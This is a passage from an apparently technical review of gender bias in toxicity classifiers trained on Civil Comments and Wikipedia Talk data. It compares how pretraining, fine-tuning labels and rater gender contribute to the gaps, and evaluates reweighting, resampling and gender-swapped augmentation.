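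Comment length cannot cause the swap gap directly, because a swap barely changes the length, but it can affect what a classifier learns. Suppose female words were more common than male words in short toxic comments but less common in long ones. A classifier trained on many short comments might then penalise female words even though the overall base rate was lower for women. Balancing the data within each length band, as Dixon and colleagues did, would remove this effect, but balancing only the totals would not.

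Insults aimed at women are a more plausible cause. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, trained classifiers on Spanish tweets and found that hate speech against women was much easier to detect than hate speech against migrants, and they suggest that slurs specific to women may have been the reason. On English tweets, their classifiers' recall was about six percentage points higher for hate speech against women than for hate speech against men. If a classifier learns that such slurs are toxic, and its word representations place them close to "woman" and "she", it may also give higher toxicity scores to comments that contain those ordinary words.

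Gendered insults in the training data could also make the gap smaller. A model that adds up a weight for each word may put most of the weight on a slur that reliably predicts toxicity, and less on the "she" next to it. Even the direction of the effect is therefore hard to predict without an experiment. A tester could remove every training comment that contains a gendered insult, retrain the classifier and measure the swap gap again on comments without insults.

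Elsafoury and Katsigiannis argue that identity-based insults are not a problem in Civil Comments, because their lists of common words contain none. That doesn't follow, since an insult can be too rare for a top-ten list and still be a strong signal wherever it appears. The comment quoted earlier that calls a woman a "bitch" comes from Civil Comments.

### Three pretrained models compared

Elsafoury and Katsigiannis tried to measure the contributions of pretraining and fine-tuning on the same task. They fine-tuned the language models ALBERT, BERT and RoBERTa on Civil Comments with human identity labels, then tested them on about 21,000 real comments that each mention a single identity, including 6,046 about women and 3,716 about men. They also made a balanced test set by adding copies of comments with the identity words changed, so that each gender appears in the same contexts with the same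 share of toxic comments.

The gender gaps below are given in percentage points, without a sign. The gaps on real comments are observed gaps, and those on the balanced set are close to swap gaps.

| | ALBERT | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, real comments | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| False positive rate, balanced set | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Detection rate, real comments | 8.1 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
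| Detection rate, balanced set | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.1 |

The balanced results for BERT are similar in size to the swap gaps that Chen and colleagues measured, which were 0.73 points for false positives and 2.33 for detection. The detection gaps on real comments are larger than the roughly six points that sampling error could easily produce with about 600 toxic comments about women and 450 about men. Without the signs of these gaps, however, nobody can tell whether the models missed more abuse of women or of men.

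The study considers three possible sources of these gaps:

- **Representation bias** means stereotypes that a language model learnt in pretraining. Two of the three measures, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, count how often the model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a less stereotyped one. The third, SEAT, measures how closely the model associates groups with particular attributes.
- **Selection bias** means that one group has a larger share of toxic comments in the fine-tuning data. It is measured as the difference between the shares, which is 2.7 points for gender, 5.3 for race and 7.7 for religion.
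- **Overamplification bias** usually means that a model exaggerates small differences in its data. Here the measure is only the difference between the number of comments about each group, scaled so that the largest difference is 1. Gender scores 0.94, race 0.97 and religion 1.

Elsafoury and Katsigiannis then correlate each source with the gaps and conclude that the fine-tuning data matters most, especially overamplification. For ALBERT, the correlation between overamplification and the gap in false positive rates is 0.988.

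These correlations are weak evidence because each rests on only three points, one each for gender, race and religion. With three points, a correlation must exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant. Only one of the 27 published correlations does, about as many as chance would produce, and it concerns pretraining rather than the comments. Selection and overamplification also rise almost in step from gender to race to religion, so the correlations can't separate their effects.

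The results differ when the three models are compared on gender alone. RoBERTa is the most gender-biased model on all three measures of representation bias. Yet on the balanced set it has the smallest gender gaps in false positives and in detection, although its gap in AUC is the largest. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results give little support to the idea that a more stereotyped language model makes a less fair classifier.

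### Removing each source of bias

The researchers also tried reducing each source of bias in turn, which tests for a cause better than a correlation does. To reduce representation bias, they used SentDebias, which estimates the gender direction in a model's internal representations and subtracts it. To reduce selection bias, they added reworded copies of toxic comments until about half of the comments about each group were toxic. To reduce overamplification, they added copies of the training comments with the identity words changed. The table gives the gender gaps on the balanced test set, again as absolute values.

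| Change | False positive gap: ALBERT, BERT, RoBERTa | Detection gap: ALBERT, BERT, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6, 0.8, 0.5 | 3.9, 3.6, 3.2 |
| Gender direction removed before fine-tuning | 0.6, 1.1, 0.6 | 3.2, 4.9, 2.2 |
| Reworded toxic comments added | 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.5 |
| Gender-swapped copies added | 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.0, 0.5, 0.9 |

BERT's original false positive gap appears as 0.8 points in one of the study's tables and as 9.0 in the others. The larger figure is probably a misprint. If so, removing the gender direction slightly widened the gap, although the study reports a large improvement.

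Removing the gender direction had little consistent effect. This could mean that pretraining contributes little to the gap, or that the method leaves most of the gender information in place. Elsafoury and Katsigiannis suggest that such methods may be superficial. Removing the direction after fine-tuning did reduce most of the gaps, but only by making the classifiers no better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.5.

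Adding reworded toxic comments nearly eliminated the gap in detection rates. But it also raised the toxic share of the training data from about a tenth to a half, so the models flagged far more comments of every kind. When a classifier catches almost all toxic comments, its detection rates can't differ much between groups.

This experiment also provides some evidence against the base-rate explanation. Swapping the gender words changed the average score by at most 0.1 points on a 100-point scale before the researchers almost equalised the toxic shares for women and men, and by 2.5 to 4.2 points afterwards. If unequal base rates caused the swap effect, equalising them should have reduced it. The higher toxic share may have magnified all differences in scores, so the result isn't conclusive.

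The swaps may have changed individual scores even though the starting figures are small, because the measure averages the changes in score before taking the absolute value. If the researchers pooled male-to-female swaps with female-to-male swaps, a rise in one direction would mostly cancel a fall in the other.

Gender-swapped copies gave the best results overall, and the classifiers became slightly more accurate. Elsafoury and Katsigiannis take this as evidence that overamplification in the training data was the main cause of the gap. But the copies equalise the toxic shares as well as the numbers of comments, and they give the model thousands of pairs that differ only in gender and have the same label. That would teach a model to ignore gender wherever it had learnt the association, including in pretraining, so the improvement doesn't show whether the gap came from the training data or the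 pretrained model.

### Whether pretraining bias carries over

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether changing the bias in word embeddings, the word vectors produced by an older kind of pretraining, also changes the bias in classifiers built on them. They made the embeddings more or less stereotyped, then used them to train hate speech classifiers on tweets. They scored the embeddings' bias with the Word Embedding Association Test, which measures how much closer words for subjects such as maths are to male words than to female ones. For English hate speech, this score had no overall relationship with the classifiers' gender gap.

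Their results still suggest that pretraining matters. Before the researchers altered the embeddings, classifiers built on fastText embeddings had precision 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for that aimed at women. With word2vec embeddings, precision was 4 points lower for men. The labelled tweets were the same, so the choice of embedding reversed the gap, even though the bias score couldn't predict it.

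One objection is that the test measured the wrong stereotype, since associating men with maths has little to do with hate speech. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the analysis with words taken from the task, such as words typical of hateful tweets. They found moderate to high correlations for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but little or no correlation for hate speech. The mismatch was therefore a flaw in the earlier study, but correcting it did not change the result for hate speech, the task closest to toxicity.

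Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) come closest to answering this question for the Jigsaw data in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*. They fine-tuned 19 language models on Jigsaw's toxicity data and compared each model's bias before fine-tuning with how much its false positive rate varied between groups afterwards. For gender, the correlation between the two was −0.12 using one standard measure of the model's initial bias and 0.26 using another. It was 0.04 using a version of the first measure with toxic words from the Jigsaw comments.

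The same toxic-word measure correlated at 0.91 with gender differences in the toxicity of text that the models wrote. So it did detect a real property of the pretrained models, which fine-tuning may have overwritten. But with only 19 models, a measured correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.5, so a moderate link is still possible.

Elsafoury and Katsigiannis attribute such null results to unbalanced test data. On their balanced set, CrowS-Pairs scores correlated positively with all three of their fairness measures, but within BERT alone two of the three correlations were negative. The choice of CrowS-Pairs is also questionable, because *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that it tracked gender bias in a task on biographies less well than some other measures did. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a strong correlation between bias in the model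 and bias in the task disappeared when the researchers measured the model's bias on a different dataset. A review in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that a bias score can change while the model's behaviour on a task stays the same.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, changed the pretrained model directly instead of relying on such scores alone. They fine-tuned several versions of RoBERTa on the Wikipedia Talk data, including one with random noise added and one with no pretraining. The pattern of false positives across 50 identity terms was broadly similar with and without pretraining (correlation 0.64).

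They then estimated how much each stage contributed, controlling for how common each term was and how long its toxic comments were. A term's false positive rate was 6.3% higher when the toxic share of comments containing it was 10 percentage points higher. A large increase of one standard deviation in the pretrained model's negative associations with the term went with a rise of only 3.7%. If the same relationship held for gender in Civil Comments, the 1.35-point difference in base rates would raise the false positive rate for male words by less than 1% of its value. This effect is too small to matter much, and it is in the opposite direction from the swap gap.

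Steed and colleagues also found the clearest evidence that pretraining can matter. After they deleted every comment that mentions an identity term from the fine-tuning data, RoBERTa still showed almost the same pattern of bias, with a correlation of 0.93, and classified the single word "gay" as toxic. Without pretraining, the same deletion left a pattern unrelated to the original one. A pretrained model can therefore be biased against a word that its fine-tuning data never mentions. The version without pretraining was much less accurate (67% against 94%), so its error pattern is less reliable evidence.

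Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated the experiment with BERT and 25 terms. They also found that the fine-tuning data explained more of the bias than pretraining did, and that deleting identity terms helped only when the model had no pretraining. However, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* reports that the bias reduction from one round of fine-tuning can carry over to later tasks, including toxicity detection. The results may differ because further training can change a model's use of a word more thoroughly than subtracting one direction does.

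These results are reasonably consistent. Fine-tuning data usually has the larger effect when it contains many examples of a word, and pretraining matters more when it contains few. Gender words are very common in Civil Comments, which suggests that the labelled comments have the larger effect. However, Chen and colleagues found a swap gap in flag rates twice as large for BERT as for ALBERT, although both were fine-tuned on the same comments. The difference is much larger than the variation between training runs, so either the model's pretraining or its design also affects the size of the gap.

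### Experiments that could separate the explanations for gender

Training a simple word-counting classifier on Civil Comments is a first step that takes little compute. The classifier has no pretraining, and a tester can read the weight it gives each word. If "she" gets a higher weight than "he", the labelled comments alone contain the association. If it doesn't, the association could still lie in phrases that such a model can't represent.

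A stronger experiment would fine-tune the same pretrained model on two versions of the data, the original comments and a mirrored set in which every gender word is replaced by its counterpart. The labels stay the same. Anything the model learns from the comments about gender words should then reverse, while anything it brings from pretraining should not. If *P* is the part of the swap gap that comes from pretraining and *D* the part that comes from the labelled comments, then

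- swap gap after training on the original comments = *P* + *D*
- swap gap after training on the mirrored comments = *P* − *D*

Pretraining's contribution, *P*, is half the sum of the two gaps, and the comments' contribution, *D*, is half the difference. If the gap were +0.9 points with the original data and −0.5 with the mirrored data, *P* would be 0.2 points and *D* would be 0.7. Adding swapped copies, unlike mirroring, pushes the whole gap towards zero and so hides where it came from.

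The calculation assumes that the two parts add up. A tester can check this by mirroring only half of the comments, which should give a gap close to *P* if the assumption holds. Gendered insults are hard to swap, so it would be sensible to run the experiment both with and without the comments that contain them. BERT's swap gap varied by about 0.1 points between Chen and colleagues' training runs, so five runs on each version should be enough to detect a contribution of a few tenths of a point.

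Training the same model from random starting values would help check *P*, since a model without pretraining should have none. As in any comparison of classifiers, the tester should set the thresholds so that both have the same overall false positive rate. Fine-tuning several pretrained models on identical data would also help. If pretraining matters, *P* should differ between them while *D* stays roughly the same.

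*Darkness Cannot Drive Out Darkness* (Elsafoury, 2023), a thesis that includes an earlier version of the study of three models, also lists replacing correlations with causal tests as future work. Even in a well-run test of this kind, a large *D* would show that the classifier learnt the association from labelled comments, but not whether people write more abusively when they use female words or raters judge the same words more harshly when they refer to a woman.

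## Testing whether the labels cause the gap

A classifier that scores "she" higher than "he" may have learned to do so from the people who wrote the training comments or from the people who rated them. Raters might label a remark toxic when it is about a woman but not when a similar one is about a man. This explanation is harder to test than the others because the classifier's errors are counted by comparing its output with the raters' labels. If the raters judged women and men by different standards, a tester who relies on their labels will either miss the difference or mistake it for an error by the classifier.

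### How a 2% change in labels moves the gap

Suppose a classifier has judged 10,000 comments about women and 10,000 about men. Raters who apply one standard to both find 1,500 toxic comments in each group. In both groups, the classifier wrongly flags 10% of the non-toxic comments and misses 25% of the toxic ones, so there is no gap.

Now suppose the raters had been stricter about women and had labelled another 200 of those comments (2% of the group) toxic. The classifier's decisions stay the same.

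| | Men | Women, same standard | Women, 200 flagged comments relabelled | Women, 200 unflagged comments relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic comments | 8,500 | 8,500 | 8,300 | 8,300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 850 | 850 | 650 | 850 |
| False positive rate | 10.0% | 10.0% | 7.8% | 10.2% |
| Toxic comments | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| Missed | 375 | 375 | 375 | 575 |
| False negative rate | 25.0% | 25.0% | 22.1% | 33.8% |

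If the classifier had flagged the 200 comments, those flags no longer count as errors, and it now seems to treat comments about men more harshly, by 2.2 points. If it had not flagged them, the false positive rate hardly changes, but the classifier seems to miss a lot of abuse of women.

The gap in the WILDS test is small enough to come from the labels in this way. The model's false positive rates for women and men would be equal if about 260 of the comments about women that were labelled toxic and that the model flagged, only 1.6% of the test comments about women, should have been labelled non-toxic. Relabelling them would widen the gap in false negative rates from 1.4 to about 4.8 points, so the classifier would still not look fair on both measures.

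A stricter labelling standard for comments about women could explain both gaps. A classifier trained on such labels would learn that borderline comments are more often toxic with "she" than with "he", so swapping male words for female ones would raise its scores. On real comments, its flags on borderline comments about women would usually match the labels, while its flags on similar comments about men would count as false positives. This is consistent with the higher base rate for men if more of the comments about men are heated. But raters who applied the same standard to both could produce the same two gaps if the comments themselves differed, so we can't tell from the gaps alone which explanation is right.

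Random mistakes in the labels have a different effect, mainly raising the false negative rate. If raters mislabelled a random 2% of the comments about women, the false negative rate would rise from 25% to about 32%, but the false positive rate would rise only from 10.0% to 10.2%. Most of the mistakes would label harmless comments as toxic, and when the classifier correctly didn't flag them, they would count as false negatives.

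In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of random label errors on several datasets, including Civil Comments grouped by sex. They kept each model fixed, flipped up to 30% of the test labels and measured how well the model's scores matched the share of positive labels in each group. In every dataset, the measured error changed by a larger percentage for the smaller group. Flipping training labels had a similar effect, and errors in as few as 5% of them could significantly change the results for small groups. These results are good evidence that fairness tests are sensitive to label errors, but random flips do not imitate raters who are stricter about one gender.

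### Wikipedia labels split by the rater's gender

The Wikipedia Talk data includes the gender of many of its raters, so researchers can train toxicity classifiers on labels from only women or only men. Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) did this in *Like trainer, like bot?*, using simple classifiers based on words and two-word phrases. Of the raters, 28.6% were women, 55.6% were men, and the rest gave no gender or chose "other". Women agreed with one another slightly less than men did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.468 against 0.494).

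Women probably found the comments more toxic than men did, although Binns and colleagues write the opposite because women's average scores were 0.043 lower. The published scale runs from −2 for "very toxic" to 2 for a "very healthy" contribution, so a lower score means a more toxic comment. In *Towards Equal Gender Representation in the Annotations of Toxic Language Detection*, Excell and Al Moubayed (2021) found almost the same difference in this data, 0.048, and interpreted it to mean that women found the comments more toxic. They also found that women labelled 1.72% more comments toxic. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* reports that women gave lower ratings in the same data, which probably also means that they found the comments more toxic.

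Binns and colleagues built their training sets from comments that had raters of both genders. For each comment, they drew ten ratings by women with replacement and averaged them. They did the same with men's ratings and with a balanced mix. They built ten sets of each kind and trained a classifier on each of the 30 sets. They tested the classifiers on new comments, using women's and men's labels in turn as the correct answers. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published true negative rates.

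| Training labels | Toxic comments caught, by women's labels | Toxic comments caught, by men's labels | False positive rate, by women's labels | False positive rate, by men's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's | 42.7% | 46.7% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Men's | 42.0% | 46.4% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Balanced | 45.2% | 49.8% | 3.2% | 3.0% |

Training the classifiers on women's rather than men's labels made little difference, changing their detection rates by less than one percentage point on either test. The choice of whose labels to treat as correct mattered much more. Every type of classifier caught at least four percentage points more of the comments men labelled toxic than of those women labelled toxic.

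The paper's figures mainly show that the classifiers miss more toxic comments when judged by women's labels than by men's. The paper describes the result as unfair to women because the classifiers produce "more false positives", but the false positive rates differ by only 0.1 to 0.3 points, and the paper itself calls them similar. If a tenth of 10,000 comments were toxic by either standard, a classifier trained on one gender's labels would miss 40 to 44 more toxic comments by women's standard than by men's, but wrongly flag only 9 to 27 more harmless ones. This matters because the two problems call for opposite changes to the threshold.

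Part of the difference may come from having fewer women than men as raters. A typical comment had ten raters, about three of them women and five or six men. Ten ratings drawn from three women repeat the same few opinions, so the women's average is noisier and any classifier would match it less well. Repeating the experiment with equal numbers of women and men per comment would remove this problem. The researchers did not intend to draw general conclusions about gender and offence.

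### Offensive words and the rater's gender

Excell and Al Moubayed used BERT to examine how women's labels differed from men's. They first trained it to predict, from a comment labelled toxic, whether the rater was a woman or a man. Although women had supplied half of the labels, the model predicted "man" 67.7% of the time. It tended to do so when a comment contained many offensive words.

The difference in the labels was small. On average, comments that men labelled "toxic" contained 0.1 more offensive words than those women labelled "toxic", and the difference was 0.28 for "very toxic" comments. The model therefore exaggerated a small difference, and its 67.7% does not mean that men are twice as likely as women to object to swearing.

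Removing offensive words from the training comments reduced bias towards guessing "man" by 55.5% in the model that guesses the rater's gender, though the paper's abstract seems to attribute this improvement to the toxicity classifiers. The results for the toxicity classifiers are less encouraging. The table shows how many toxic comments they caught in unaltered test data.

| Training labels | Offensive words in training comments | Caught, by women's labels | Caught, by men's labels |
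|---|---|---|---|
| Women's | Kept | 79.9% | 85.3% |
| Women's | Removed | 79.4% | 85.3% |
| Men's | Kept | 76.8% | 83.7% |
| Men's | Removed | 77.5% | 83.9% |

As in the earlier study, the classifiers caught a larger share of the comments that men labelled toxic than of those that women labelled toxic. Removing offensive words did little to reduce this difference, which stayed at about six points.

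It did make them better at recognising abuse without swearing. On test comments stripped of offensive words, they caught 12 to 13 percentage points more of the toxic ones than classifiers trained on the original text. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed. The paper reports an average gain of 0.4%, but its table shows this gain only for classifiers trained on men's labels, and a loss of 0.2 points for those trained on women's.

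On average across all the comparisons, classifiers trained on women's labels caught 1.8 percentage points more of the toxic comments than those trained on men's. They did better even when men's labels counted as correct. But Excell and Al Moubayed do not report false positives, so the classifiers trained on women's labels may have flagged more comments overall, toxic or not.

### Who flags what

Larger studies suggest that a rater's gender usually matters less than other traits. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. With other traits held constant, the odds that a woman called a comment toxic were 0.95 times those for a man, a difference that was not statistically significant. The odds were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ people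 as for others, 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who considered it unimportant, and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content as for those who had not.

A small average difference could still hide a larger one on comments about a particular gender. The evidence on text about women is inconsistent. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), 44 women and 65 men checked tweets for misogynistic hate speech. In the first phase, women tagged 42.4% of the tweets as hate speech and men 31.4%, but the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

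Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, found the opposite pattern. They gathered ratings of posts about eight groups, with three raters from the group and three from outside it for each post. Women rated posts about women as less toxic than other raters did. The raters' task differed from the one in the tweet study, because the posts were machine-generated and the researchers asked whether each would be toxic to the group it targeted. That question may lead outsiders to try harder to imagine offence.

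Neither study included a matching set of posts about men, so neither can show whether women and men differ specifically on text that mentions women or in the same way on any text.

*Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2024; appeared at a 2025 conference) comes closer to the necessary comparison. It covers about 136,000 hate speech labels with details of both the rater and the target, including women and men in both roles. Raters from a targeted group differed significantly from other raters of the same posts for 16 of 29 traits. For 10 of those 16, members of the group flagged more hate than outsiders did, but most differences were mild.

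Men were among the raters who tended to flag less hate overall. But when men and other raters disagreed about hate against gay people, men gave the harsher label in about 87% of cases (calculated from the published score). The target of the hate can therefore reverse the usual difference between rater groups. The paper's discussion doesn't single out women's ratings of hate against women or men's ratings of hate against men, but the researchers released their full list of significant differences. Hate speech is also a narrower category than toxicity, and the posts do not come from Jigsaw's collections.

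The best evidence for Civil Comments concerns identities other than male and female. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* compared ratings of the same 25,500 comments from three separate pools: African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and raters from neither group. The LGBTQ pool was slightly more likely than the third pool to call comments toxic, while the African American pool did not differ significantly from the third.

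Although these average differences were small, the pools disagreed more on some individual comments, in both directions. On about 12% of comments, a specialised pool's average rating differed from the third pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of these comments, 71% mentioned one of the identities, compared with about half of those on which the pools agreed exactly. Women's and men's ratings of comments that mention gender might differ in the same way, but the study had no separate pools for women and men.

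### What averaging can and cannot fix

Pooling many ratings should reduce the effect of any one rater's gender. Suppose women were 1.7 percentage points more likely than men to call a comment toxic. Raising women's share of the ratings from 34%, as in the Wikipedia data, to 50% would then change the average by less than 0.3 points.

The raters' gender could matter more if women and men disagreed only about comments that mention one gender. Female and male raters would have to differ by about eight points on those comments to shift the average by 1.35 points, the difference in base rates between comments about men and comments about women in Civil Comments. This is possible, since they differed by 11 points on the misogyny tweets, but most comments about women are probably less contentious.

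Some direct evidence also supports pooling. The classifiers that Binns and colleagues trained on balanced labels caught more toxic comments than the others by either gender's standard, though they also wrongly flagged slightly more. Suvarna and colleagues trained classifiers on labels from different groups and measured how often each classifier matched the judgements of the groups the posts were about. Labels from those groups gave 75.2% accuracy, pooled labels 74.9% and outsiders' labels 72.3%. The first two differ by only about two of the 669 test posts.

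But averaging can't remove a double standard that female and male raters share. Suppose 40% of all people would call a borderline remark toxic when it is about a man, and 45% when it is about a woman. If ten raters judge each version and a toxic label requires more than half of them, the version about a man gets that label 17% of the time and the version about a woman 26% of the time. With 100 raters, the figures would be about 2% and 13%. More ratings reduce the role of chance, but they leave the double standard in place and can widen the gap in labels for remarks near the cutoff.

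Some differences between raters are not biases that need correcting. Giorgi and colleagues point out that hate speech has no reference set of correct labels, and that people from a targeted group may notice something that others miss. If a comment would drive more women than men out of a discussion, women's and men's labels can differ and still be accurate for each group. Raters may also be right to judge the female version of a remark more harshly, as with the comment about a book by a woman.

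Binns and colleagues argue that no classifier can be neutral between such standards. A tester can report error rates separately against women's, men's and pooled labels to show how much the result depends on the choice of labels. Splitting by gender will still miss much of the disagreement, because people within the same demographic group seem to differ a great deal. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted a classifier's threshold to each person's ratings, its accuracy improved by 86% on average, compared with 22% when they adjusted it to demographic groups.

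### Rating both versions of a comment

These studies do not test the main question about the gender gap, whether raters judge the same remark differently when it is about a woman rather than a man. The experiments on rater gender used the Wikipedia Talk data, which has no labels for the genders a comment mentions. Civil Comments has those labels and individual ratings, but Excell and Al Moubayed wrote in 2021 that the Wikipedia collection was the only toxic-language collection that included the raters' gender. They left the link between raters' identities and the identities in comments to future work.

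An easy first test would sort the Wikipedia comments by their gender words. For each comment that both women and men rated, the tester would subtract the men's average rating from the women's, then compare these differences between comments with female words and those with male words. This would show whether women and men disagree more about one gender, but not whether they share a double standard.

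A direct test would have new raters label comments and their gender-swapped versions. Each rater would see only one version of a comment, chosen at random, so that nobody could guess the purpose by comparing the two. With ten ratings for each version of 1,000 comments, the tester could measure the average difference between versions in the share of "toxic" answers to within about 1.5 percentage points. That takes 20,000 ratings, far fewer than the 382,500 collected for *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*. Recording the raters' gender would also show whether women and men respond differently to the swap.

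The tester could then compare the raters with the classifier on the same pairs. If raters treat both versions alike but the classifier flags the female version more often, a double standard among raters is probably not the cause. If the raters and the classifier are both harsher on the female version, the classifier may have learnt this from the labels, and training it on the new ratings would not fix it. New raters may have different standards from those who labelled Civil Comments before its release in 2019, so it would help to have them re-rate some unaltered comments and check how closely their ratings match the original labels.

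## Reducing the gap, and what each method costs

Developers can try to close a gender gap by changing the training comments, the training objective or the rule that turns scores into flags. In Civil Comments, the observed gap in flag rates is negative and the swap gap is positive, so raising the scores of comments about women narrows the observed gap but can widen the swap gap.

The methods also differ in the labels they need, and in whether the classifier must know which gender each new comment mentions.

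| Method | What the developer needs | Gender known when the classifier runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling or reweighting | Toxicity and gender labels | No |
| Gender-swapped copies | Toxicity labels and a list of word pairs | No |
| Group DRO | Toxicity labels, and labels for any identity groups it should protect | No |
| Penalty for unequal accuracy | Toxicity and gender labels | No |
| Separate thresholds | Toxicity and gender labels for validation comments, but no retraining | Yes, or a second classifier must guess it |

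### Balancing toxicity between women and men

Reweighting makes some training comments count for more than others, so that toxicity is equally common among comments about women and comments about men. The weight of a comment is

weight = P(label) / P(label | gender)

In the training data of Chen and colleagues, 10.9% of all comments are toxic, compared with 10.0% of those about women and 12.1% of those about men. A toxic comment therefore gets a weight of 1.09 if it is about a woman and 0.90 if it is about a man. A harmless comment gets 0.99 if it is about a woman and 1.01 if it is about a man. Training multiplies the model's error on each comment by its weight.

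In *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) derive this formula by treating the data as a skewed sample from a population in which a comment's label does not depend on the group it mentions. They assume that only the group and the label affect which comments enter the sample. This assumption is doubtful for gender in Civil Comments, where comments about men may be more heated.

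Resampling gets a similar result by copying or deleting comments. In the same data, copying about 590 toxic comments about women would raise the share of comments about women that are toxic to 12.1%, the same as for men. Deleting about 4,260 harmless comments about women would do the same, but it wastes data. When Chen and colleagues trained models to predict occupations from biographies, undersampling, which deletes examples, lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points, while other methods stayed within 0.3 points of the untreated model.

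### Training on both versions of each comment

Counterfactual data augmentation adds a gender-swapped copy of every training comment, with the same label. Treating "he" and "she" differently then does not reduce the training loss, and the base rate of toxicity becomes the same for comments with male terms and comments with female terms.

The method doubles the training data and has the same problems as the automatic swaps described earlier, including labels that no longer fit. Zhang and colleagues add that it assumes any text is equally plausible about either gender, so it produces sentences such as "He gives birth."

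### How the treated models did

Chen and colleagues trained BERT with each method and measured both gaps. The table gives the female rate minus the male rate in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Flag rate: observed, swap | False positive rate: observed, swap | Detection rate: observed, swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | −2.79, +0.89 | −1.28, +0.73 | −2.77, +2.33 |
| Augmentation | −3.02, +0.25 | −1.52, +0.24 | −2.62, +0.36 |
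| Oversampling | −1.21, +1.33 | −0.20, +0.88 | +2.21, +5.24 |
| Undersampling | −1.54, +1.67 | −0.37, +1.34 | +1.61, +4.56 |
| Reweighting | −1.44, +1.44 | −0.39, +1.05 | +2.09, +4.92 |
| Oversampling and augmentation | −2.09, +0.18 | −0.79, +0.15 | −1.11, +0.39 |
| Undersampling and augmentation | −1.90, +0.11 | −0.57, +0.11 | −1.66, +0.14 |
| Reweighting and augmentation | −1.76, +0.33 | −0.62, +0.24 | +0.56, +1.08 |

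Augmentation removed nearly three quarters of the swap gap in flag rates, but the observed gap stayed at about −3. It widened slightly, by an amount within the variation between runs, although ALBERT's observed gap also widened, from −2.73 to −3.14. We would expect the observed gap to widen if female words had been partly offsetting the lower scores of comments about women.

Oversampling had the opposite effect, more than halving the observed gap in flag rates but raising the swap gap by half. Undersampling and reweighting showed the same pattern, as did all three methods on ALBERT.

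Zero is the wrong target for the observed gap in flag rates because the base rates differ. A perfect classifier would have a gap of −2.07 on this data, and the classifier with equal error rates in the earlier worked example would have a gap of about −1.3. Oversampling's gap of −1.21 is close to the equal-error figure, so moving it closer to zero would probably make the error rates less equal. Zero is a more sensible target for the false positive gap, and oversampling nearly reached it.

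The swap gap probably rises because the rebalanced data requires higher scores for comments about women, and the model can easily produce them by adding a little to the score for words such as "she". If we assume, as before, that the observed gap is the swap gap plus the effect of everything else in the comments, then a heavier penalty on female words accounts for 0.44 of oversampling's 1.58-point improvement. For undersampling, it accounts for most of the improvement, 0.78 of 1.25 points.

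This conflict occurs only on some datasets. In Chen and colleagues' biographies, the two gaps have the same sign for most occupations, and reweighting reduced both. Zhang and colleagues got a similar result on a collection of sexist tweets, where untreated models tend to classify harmless female wording as sexist. On template sentences, reweighting cut the gender gap in false positive rates from roughly 15 points to 6, and swapped copies cut it to 5. Reweighting lowers the scores of female words in the tweets and raises them in Civil Comments, because the gender with the higher base rate is different in each dataset.

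The AUC of the BERT models stayed between 0.924 and 0.932, so none of the methods made the models noticeably worse at ranking toxic comments above harmless ones. But AUC does not depend on a threshold, so it doesn't measure how many comments a model flags, and Chen and colleagues don't report that number. If oversampling made the model flag more comments, that could explain part of the rise in the swap gap.

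### Combining the methods

The combined methods reduced both gaps. Undersampling with augmentation brought the observed gap in flag rates to −1.90 and the swap gap to +0.11. By the same calculation as before, everything other than the gender words now contributes −2.0 points, almost exactly the difference in base rates. The observed false positive gap improved less than with oversampling alone, narrowing to −0.57 rather than −0.20.

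The order of swapping and resampling matters. For Civil Comments, Chen and colleagues made the swapped copies first, then balanced the original comments by their original gender and the copies by their new gender. When they resampled before making the copies, oversampling almost eliminated the swap gap (+0.01) but hardly changed the observed gap (−2.73). They suspect that comments mentioning both genders are the cause.

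The effect of reweighting also depended on how the copies were weighted. Giving each copy the weight for its new gender left a swap gap of +0.65, while giving every copy a weight of 1 left +0.33. Chen and colleagues seem to have picked the best variants using the same results they report, so these figures may make the methods look slightly better than they are.

Augmenting the pretraining data does not replace augmenting the fine-tuning data. Zari, a version of ALBERT pretrained with gender-swapped text, had slightly larger gaps than ordinary ALBERT on the biographies unless its fine-tuning data also included swapped copies.

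### Balancing toxic and harmless comments

The methods in *WILDS* target a different problem, the groups of comments on which a classifier is least accurate. The simplest samples toxic and harmless comments equally often during training, regardless of gender. Group DRO adjusts the balance as training goes on. As Bai and colleagues formulate it, the aim is to find the model whose highest average loss over any group is as low as possible:

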